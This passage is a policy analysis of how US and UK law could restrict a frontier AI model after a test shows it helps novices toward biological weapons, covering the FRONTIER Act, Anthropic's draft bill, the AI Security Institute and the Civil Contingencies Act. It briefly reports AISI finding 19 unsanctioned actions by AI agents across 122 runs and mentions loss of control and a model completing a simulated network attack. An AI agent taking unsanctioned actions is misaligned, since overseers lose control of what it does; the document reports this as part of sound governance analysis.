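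In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute says it is very unlikely that the government could use such a law to stop a cyber-attack immediately. He also expects companies to do the minimum the rules require and stop competing on safety. His first objection has some merit for a fast-moving cyber-attack, but much less for a biological danger, because a novice would need weeks or months in a laboratory to turn it into a weapon.

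### What counts as imminent under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk much as California does, with the same thresholds for casualties and damage, and a risk can meet the definition before anyone is hurt. For weapons, the model must give help "that is not publicly available".

The Secretary of Commerce could act only if the risk was also imminent, which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Whether the example finding is enough depends on the word "present". Read literally, it covers any catastrophic risk that already exists, including one from a model on sale today, even if any attack is years away. A strong capability finding could prove that such a risk exists.

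A developer would say that this reading makes "imminent" meaningless, since every existing risk would be imminent. Another part of the bill supports this objection. It requires an independent evaluator to alert the Secretary when a model's safeguards are inadequate "in a manner that poses an imminent catastrophic risk", a phrase that would add little if every poorly controlled catastrophic risk were imminent. The Supreme Court has also been willing to read a defined term in light of its ordinary meaning, as it did with "chemical weapon" in *Bond v. United States* (2014). The literal reading is arguable, but a cautious official would want more than the trial result, such as evidence that the safeguards were easy to bypass or that a group was trying to use the model. Congress could settle the question by specifying whether the attack itself must be close or only the danger.

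An order would start as provisional, and the Secretary could issue it on a preliminary view of the evidence, before any technical assessment. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent to allow this. The developer would then have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. A final order would need a written finding with facts and reasons, and the Secretary would have to publish it with sensitive details removed.

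These protections are much better than those Anthropic had in June, when it received a letter without detailed evidence. But courts could not normally review a provisional order until a final one replaced it. The June order lasted 18 days, so under this bill it could have ended before a judge looked at the evidence. The bill makes a narrow exception for claims that the emergency power itself, or the Secretary's authority, is unconstitutional. A developer that objected only to the power's use in one case might have to wait for a final order.

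The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who used export controls for that purpose would be acting unlawfully. The official could still try to cite another ground, such as diversion to a foreign military, as Commerce did with Anthropic. The developer would then have to convince a court that the stated ground was not the real one. Oddly, officials might have more freedom to use other laws if they believed a risk was serious but not imminent, because the exclusivity rule would not apply.

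### Who would have to tell Commerce

The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Unlike California's definition of such an incident, the bill's definition covers theft of a model's weights and loss of control even when nobody is hurt. It does not cover test results.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes the bill as requiring large developers to report catastrophic risk from their models. The bill's text is weaker: it requires the Commerce Department to set up a channel for such reports, but developers only have to submit a summary, usually every three months, of risks from their own internal use of the models. A developer could therefore argue, as it could in California, that the summary need not cover a danger from customers' use.

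A capability finding could trigger a reporting duty under the bill, but the duty would fall on evaluators. The very largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by Commerce, as their evaluator. If "emergent model capabilities" showed that its earlier favourable assessment was no longer valid, the evaluator would have seven days to tell Commerce and the developer. If it concluded that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours. Newsom's advisers recommended a similar duty for California, but without a firm deadline.

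The duty would apply only to evaluators of developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The example company, with $2 billion in revenue, might meet the revenue threshold over three years but would need unusually high AI spending to meet the other. Its model could be as dangerous as a larger rival's. Commerce could raise these thresholds by regulation but could not lower them.

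### How much evidence an order should need

On 10 June, two days before Commerce took his company's models offline, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the government to require testing of frontier models and for releases to be "blocked or reversed" if models did not meet high safety standards. He compared the models to aeroplanes (Turan, 2026). Under that approach, a failed test is enough to block a release, so the example finding could stop a launch if it put the model below the standard.

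The draft bill that Anthropic showed to lawmakers in October would also require the danger to be imminent, not just foreseeable, and Commerce would have to persuade a judge. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the bill would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill reflected proposals the company had published earlier in the year. But it requires more of the government than Amodei's comparison with aeroplanes suggests, since an aviation regulator can refuse to certify an aircraft without showing that a crash is imminent. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic made a similar proposal to California in the same week.

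The Atlantic Council proposes limiting emergency orders further. Before making a company suspend a public model, the government would have to produce a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm". It would send the finding to congressional committees within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless officials had new evidence. CAISI would assess the model, and Commerce's export bureau could enforce a restriction only on the basis of a written finding from CAISI.

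The procedure is sensible, but requiring "ongoing harm" would rule out any emergency order based on a capability finding. The government would have to wait until people were being hurt, and if the harm were a contagious disease, a recall at that point might achieve little. The same 30-day limit and written reasons could work with a different test, such as strong evidence that a model gives serious help towards making a weapon and that its safeguards do not prevent this.

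Cato objects that nobody has set limits on the government comparable to those the government wants for companies. The executive can act without publishing criteria, giving reasons or allowing an appeal. An Anthropic customer did sue over the June order, so Cato goes too far when it suggests that this leaves companies no way to reach a court. But a judge will find it harder to rule that officials broke a standard if none was published. This is an argument for a carefully written statute at least as much as against any power to restrict.

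In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that Congress should create an agency to review the security of AI models, with its own emergency remedies and protections against industry influence. Critics would expect companies or politicians to capture such an agency. Rasser replies that without one, a private company's untested claims had already determined what happened to a rival's product. A permanent agency could also repeat a disputed test before acting.

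Consumer and safety groups are more worried about companies writing their own rules. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others asked for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent evaluations before models are deployed internally or externally, and a federal minimum that states could exceed (ARI, 2026). The FRONTIER Act as introduced would instead bar states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets.

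### Where the bills stand

The Senate talks involved the Republican leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their proposal would have imposed a "duty of care" requiring developers to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof of those steps. That would give officials a reason to ask for the example trial before any harm occurred.

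Competing proposals soon emerged alongside the talks. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill. In October the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee published a separate plan to address catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The negotiators had made no visible progress by late October.

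LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page shows that the bill was referred to two House committees. Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that the Kill Switch Act was also still in committee. A week earlier, Trahan had published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would let states keep stricter laws, but no new text had followed. Lieu wants his bill passed before the current Congress ends in early January, when unpassed bills lapse. If it lapses, he could reintroduce it with a better chance of a vote, because his party will then control the House and he will hold its fourth-highest post there.

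The President may be a bigger obstacle. In September Trump dismissed calls from AI executives for a slowdown and called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). If he vetoed a bill, its supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him.

### The example finding under the proposed powers

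In version A, the FRONTIER Act would let Commerce restrict the model while only the company's staff were using it. It is unclear whether the European Commission could do the same. The Secretary of Commerce would first have to learn of the trial, and the company might not have to disclose it until the launch. A short order against an unreleased model would be easier to defend under the First Amendment because it would not interrupt any customer's speech. The Kill Switch Act would not give Homeland Security any power at this stage.

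In version B, Commerce would normally have to let the company fix the problem before issuing an order. The company might add a biology filter and argue that no imminent risk remained. If the filter failed, Commerce could limit its order to biological questions or to unvetted customers, because the bill allows partial restrictions. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to take the same evidence to a judge while the model stayed on sale.

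In version C, the result could reach the government within days under the FRONTIER Act if the evaluator held a licence from Commerce and was working for one of the very largest developers. A university laboratory that obtained the same result would have no duty to report it, and the bill's public reporting channel, like California's, is only for critical safety incidents.

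## The United Kingdom: a government evaluator without powers, and emergency law

No UK statute requires a developer to tell the government that a model has a dangerous capability, and no regulator has a general power to stop a release because of one. The government relies on its own evaluator, the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models when their developers agree. If AISI found a dangerous capability and the developer refused to act, ministers would have to use laws that Parliament wrote for other purposes. The broadest is the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make temporary emergency law. AISI's finding could help justify using that Act but would probably not be enough alone.

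Two parliamentary committees described these gaps in autumn 2026. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* says that regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block those with unacceptable risks. The laws that might apply mostly do so after someone deploys a system. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* lists ten gaps, including no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt deployment.

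### Access by agreement

AISI, founded in 2023, is a research organisation within the government's science department. Developers give it models before deployment under voluntary agreements, and it tests the models' capabilities and safeguards. In May 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs that AISI had worked with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, and with Anthropic on Mythos, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026).

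A developer can end this access, and the US government can obstruct it. In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until US officials had reviewed them. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* attributes the report to two unnamed people who spoke to Politico. In a letter that month, AISI cited Anthropic as saying that no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1 at its release. The June export order would have had a similar effect, because AISI's British staff were foreign persons under its terms.

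On 12 October Narayan said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not list the others. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. British ministers can only negotiate with a developer that refuses an evaluation, whereas the European Commission can fine it.

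### Where AISI's results go

AISI's role is to build evidence about AI risks to inform government decisions, according to Narayan's answer to a parliamentary question, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its warnings can reach the prime minister quickly. On 29 November, its directors warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though they called this highly uncertain. Burnham quoted the letter to MPs the next day and published it that afternoon.

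AISI also works with the security agencies, including the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. It shares results with the developer so the company can fix a weak safeguard before launch.

The developer then decides for itself what to do. On 13 October MPs asked companies how they would respond if MI5, MI6, GCHQ or AISI showed that a model was dangerous. OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon said the company would check the warning at once and could pause training or deployment, or decide not to release the model. Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic said his company would withdraw a model if any of those bodies presented convincing evidence. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that both men warned their companies could not always switch off a model running on another company's infrastructure.

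These statements are useful because a minister could quote them back to a reluctant company. But the company still decides what counts as convincing. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when the government and a developer disagree about how safe a model is.

AISI publishes some of its evaluations, but no law requires it to publish any particular result. Anyone could request a result under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, but the exemptions for national security and commercial interests would probably cover most of a biological finding. A developer may also influence what outsiders can read. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained to Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).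 Byrne did not name the evaluator, but any body that tests a model by agreement could face similar pressure.

### How British authorities responded to AISI's findings

AISI reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result did not show that Mythos could break into a well-protected company. In May AISI reported that a newer version of the model finished the exercise more often. According to Narayan's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), AISI estimated the same month that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could handle had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that pace.

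These capability findings came from tests, not from an attack. No UK authority is known to have restricted a model because of them. British authorities concentrated on the organisations that attackers might target. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates banks and other financial firms, reviewed how those firms were preparing for models with cyber capabilities. It warned that such models find weaknesses faster than many firms can respond, according to TLT (2026). In two pilots, the government used frontier AI to find and fix more than a thousand vulnerabilities in its own systems.

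Repairs like these suit a cyber finding, but they have no close equivalent in biology, and neither do the encryption flaws that companies disclosed to the US government. In October the government announced £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab that will detect and track biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Faster detection could limit an outbreak, but it would not stop a novice from using the example model.

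In August AISI reported 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents across 122 runs. This was evidence about how the agents behaved, not how much they could help an attacker, and some of the problems arose in AISI's own work. Narayan named AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic as the organisations that had reported such incidents over the summer. Days earlier, a committee chair had asked him which reporting requirements applied to AI incidents (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

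The government gave its main answer on 12 October, when it said it would examine how to identify and report "near miss incidents", according to Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*. A near miss is an event in which something almost went wrong, so a rule limited to near misses might leave out the example trial, in which the model did what the novices asked.

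### Employees who report a finding

British law protects employees better than the EU's whistleblower directive in one respect, because they don't have to allege that anyone has broken the law. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, workers can make a protected disclosure if they reasonably believe that it is in the public interest and tends to show a likely danger to someone's health or safety. A scientist in London who reported the example finding could argue that it showed such a danger, although an employer would say that one laboratory milestone did not make harm "likely".

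The scientist has the clearest protection when reporting inside the company or to a body on an official list, which does not appear to include AISI. A scientist who went to AISI first would have to meet stricter conditions, such as showing that the danger was exceptionally serious. The Act protects only workers, so it would not help an independent evaluation firm if a developer sued it or cancelled its contract.

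### What ministers can do under the Civil Contingencies Act

Part 2 of the Act defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the UK, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. Damage to human welfare includes death, illness, and disruption of food, energy or health services. The event or situation may be outside the UK.

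The King normally makes emergency regulations on ministers' advice. A senior minister, such as the Prime Minister or a Secretary of State, can make them directly if waiting for the King would cause serious delay. Whoever makes them must be satisfied that:

- an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur;
- the regulations are necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some aspect or effect of it;
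- the need for them is urgent.

If those conditions hold, the regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could. A minister might order a developer to stop serving British users, forbid data centres in Britain to host the model, and require internet providers to block it. The regulations must be proportionate and compatible with human rights law, and a court can strike them down. The maximum prison sentence for disobeying them is only three months.

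### Whether a finding alone can be an emergency

The definition covers a situation that "threatens" serious damage, so nobody needs to have been hurt, and the Act allows regulations to prevent an effect as well as to limit one. A minister could argue that selling a model that triples novices' success is such a situation. On that view, the emergency is already occurring in version B, even if nobody has begun to build a weapon. Version A could also qualify if the launch were a few days away, because the dangerous situation would be "about to occur".

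This argument is stronger because a deliberate epidemic could kill far more people than most of the emergencies Parliament had in mind. The minister would also have some evidence that people want biological weapons. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, has described rogue actors' interest in using AI for such weapons. Booth-Smith told the same committee that models that help people create biological or chemical weapons could cause real harm, according to LBC's *OpenAI 'not racing to the bottom' on AI safety, MPs told*.

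A developer would answer that a threat means more than a possibility. The Act says that a situation threatens human welfare "only if" it involves, causes or may cause harms on its list. That wording limits which kinds of harm count, but it does not make every situation that might lead to a death an emergency. Otherwise a chemical plant or a laboratory storing dangerous viruses would be a permanent emergency, and ministers could govern it by decree.

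The trial covered only one stage of the work, so a long gap remains between its result and an epidemic. McCallum's warning is evidence of interest, but not of a plot involving this model. Official forecasts also tend to cover a longer period than "about to occur" suggests. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the NCSC has told Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years. Such a forecast is a good reason to strengthen defences now but a poor basis for emergency regulations.

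The tests of necessity and urgency may also be hard to meet. If the developer has said it would withdraw a model when shown convincing evidence, the minister should probably ask it to do so first. A novice might also need months to turn the model's help into a weapon, which could give Parliament time to pass an ordinary law. The minister could reply that stopping the help is itself urgent, because nobody can make a person forget what the model has taught them.

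The trial result alone would probably not satisfy a court. A court would be more sympathetic if AISI had repeated the trial and found that the safeguards were easy to bypass, and the company had not fixed them when asked. The case for using the Act would be strongest if a company were about to publish the model's weights. Nobody could reverse that release, so a delay of even a few days would matter, and the planned release date would show that the danger was imminent.

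### Time limits and the Covid-19 precedent

A minister must put emergency regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable. They lapse seven days later unless both the Commons and the Lords approve them. Even with approval, they expire after 30 days, though the government can make new ones if the conditions still hold.

If a minister made regulations against the example model on 1 March and laid them before Parliament on 2 March, both Houses would have to approve them by the end of 8 March, and they would expire at the end of 30 March. The US order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, so similar British regulations could have lasted as long without being renewed. But the example model would be just as capable on 31 March, so the government would have to obtain better safeguards or a new statute by then, or keep asking Parliament to treat the same danger as an emergency.

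Ministers did not use these powers in the Covid-19 pandemic, even though people were already dying. They relied mainly on the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984 and the Coronavirus Act 2020, which Parliament passed in six days. The government held that the 2004 Act suited sudden emergencies in which Parliament had no time to legislate. Critics replied that the 2004 Act would have given Parliament more control, because it set a seven-day deadline and required the regulations to be renewed every month.

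That decision does not limit what a court would allow in another emergency, but it makes the Act unlikely to be used in response to a capability finding. A developer would argue that a government with time to pass a law during a pandemic also has time to pass one about a laboratory result. The 1984 Act would be an awkward substitute because its powers concern infection and contamination, not software that might help someone cause them.

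### Whether emergency regulations could reach a US developer

Most leading developers are in the United States or China, outside what the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee calls the UK's "jurisdictional reach". Emergency regulations would work best against people and equipment in Britain. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a minister could give it orders directly. OpenAI and Anthropic have staff and customers in Britain, which would give them a strong reason to comply, but British officials could not enter a data centre in California and turn off a server.

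A domestic ban would also do little about an attacker abroad. British users might get round an internet block with a VPN, or run the model on their own machines if its weights were public. A British order could therefore slow access at home, but it would protect the public much better if other governments acted too.

### Other laws a minister might try

Four other measures deal with weapons, sensitive technology or threats to national security. Three are law, and the fourth is a bill the government still intends to pass.

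| Measure | What must happen before the government can use it | Would the example finding be enough? | Does it reach a US developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export rules on weapons of mass destruction | Someone plans to send goods, software or technology abroad that may help make such a weapon | Not without an export and a reason to link it to a weapon | Mainly for exports from the UK |
| National Security and Investment Act 2021 | Someone acquires, or plans to acquire, control of a company or asset | No | Yes, if the company or asset has a link to the UK and there is an acquisition |
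| Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, Part 7 | Someone keeps or uses listed pathogens or toxins | No | Only at premises in the UK |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | A threat to national security arises from the computer systems of a regulated service | No | Only if it provides a regulated service in the UK |

The export rules resemble the American ones. The government can tell an exporter that an item may be intended for a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and the exporter then needs a licence even if the item is not on any control list. Items can include software and technology sent electronically, so the rule could stop a London laboratory from sending model weights to a suspicious buyer overseas. It would be of little use against the example developer, which runs its model in California and exports nothing from Britain. Because the rule covers only exports, it also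 could not stop a British customer from using the model in Britain.

Under the National Security and Investment Act, an "asset" can include software or technical knowledge, and acquiring a right to use it can count as gaining control. In 2022 the government used the Act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. If the example developer licensed its weights to a British firm, the government could examine the deal and then block it or impose conditions. The government might even argue that a business subscription to the model gives the customer control of an asset, though using the Act against thousands of ordinary subscriptions would fit poorly with its purpose. The risk must also come from the acquisition, and a trial revealing that a model was already dangerous is not an acquisition.

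Part 7 of the 2001 Act requires laboratories that hold dangerous organisms to notify the government, tell the police who has access, and follow security orders. Ministers can require them to dispose of the material if its security is inadequate. As under the US select agent rules, officials could act against a laboratory that used a listed pathogen in the novice trial, but not against the AI model. Another part of the Act restricts the disclosure of some nuclear information, but there is no equivalent for biological information.

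Section 54 of the Terrorism Act 2000 comes closer to covering what the model tells people. It is a crime under that section to provide instruction in making biological weapons, including by making the instruction generally available. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendant wanted an attack, but the defendant has a defence if it proves that its purpose was wholly unconnected with terrorism. A company selling a general-purpose model would normally rely on that defence. The offence could matter more to someone who released a specialised weapons assistant for extremists.

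The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make providers of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours, and would extend the rules to data centres and companies that manage other firms' computer systems. It would also let ministers direct regulated companies in the interests of national security. Training a model does not by itself make a company regulated, but one that runs a large data centre or provides cloud computing in Britain may already be covered. A minister might then use a direction to deal with a model that threatened to break into that company's systems. The power would be a poor fit for the example model, which threatens people through biology. On 1 December, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* still promised to pass the bill.

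### Plans for a new law

While AISI was still called the AI Safety Institute, the government agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said it would soon consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. It also planned to give the institute a statutory basis, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. Neither the binding rules nor the institute's statutory basis had become law by early December 2026.

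By April 2026 Narayan was saying that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems "at the point of use". This makes some sense for a general-purpose technology, because a hospital regulator understands medical uses better than a central AI office would. But it fits the example badly, because the dangerous user is a private person in a laboratory, and no sector regulator supervises that person's use of a chatbot.

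Narayan's update to Parliament on 7 September described the summer's incidents but announced no bill on frontier AI. A week later the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. It wants heavier duties for riskier systems, and due diligence duties for both developers and the companies that deploy their models. But the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, had told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. Even if that is true, data protection law does not stop a company from selling a model that helps people grow pathogens.

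The government had two months to answer the committee (Rijo, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, 2026). The deadline fell in mid-November, and the government appears not to have published a reply by early December. In a letter to Byrne on 23 September, Narayan (2026) said only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary", without saying what a law would contain.

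The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published a more specific plan on 18 November. It wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service whose risks the company cannot control. Developers would have to report near misses as well as incidents, and designated high-risk systems would need an independently scrutinised assessment before deployment.

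Under this plan a capability finding could block a launch, but its effect after launch is less clear. The committee says that a material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use should trigger a new assessment. In version B only the company's knowledge of the model has changed, so a developer could argue that the trigger does not apply. A bill could close this gap by adding new evidence to the list of triggers.

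If the regulator is kept separate from AISI, developers may give AISI more candid access because it can't ban their products. But the regulator would then depend on AISI to pass on results promptly, and the law would have to specify when AISI must do so, especially if a company had shared its model in confidence.

Burnham took up several of the committee's themes on 30 November. He called for developers to be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and for independent experts to check how they manage those risks, possibly from inside the laboratories. He will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. He did not announce a British power to restrict models. International agreement would help with the problem of jurisdiction, but the leaders' summit is not until November 2027. The Business, Innovation,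 Science and Trade Committee warned ministers not to delay domestic safeguards while they negotiate.

A private member's bill on superintelligence is also before Parliament, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. MPs or peers outside the government introduce such bills, which seldom pass unless ministers support them.

### The example finding in the United Kingdom

In version A, the company can keep the trial result from every British authority. If it has given AISI early access, the institute may discover the same danger, though a new trial with novices would take months. AISI could then warn ministers and ask the company to delay the launch. A minister who wanted to force a delay could plausibly claim an emergency only if the release was close and the safeguards looked weak. If the company planned to keep the model inside its Californian offices, a British order would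 have almost nothing to restrict.

In version B, the company still has no duty to report, even though British customers are using the model. Officials who hear of the result can ask the company to add safeguards or withdraw the model, and can remind it of what OpenAI and Anthropic told MPs. If it refuses, emergency regulations could cut off British users within a day or so, but the government would have to defend them in Parliament within a week and perhaps in court soon afterwards. The government's case would be stronger if AISI had confirmed the uplift with the safeguards switched on.

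In version C, an independent evaluator can take the result to AISI if its contracts allow, but nobody has to act on it. If AISI is the evaluator, ministers could learn of the danger before the developer's board does. AISI could also share the result with foreign governments, subject to any confidentiality terms. The US Commerce Department could then consider an export order, and the EU's scientific panel could use the figures in an alert to the AI Office. A British finding might therefore lead to a restriction in the US or EU before it led to one in the UK.
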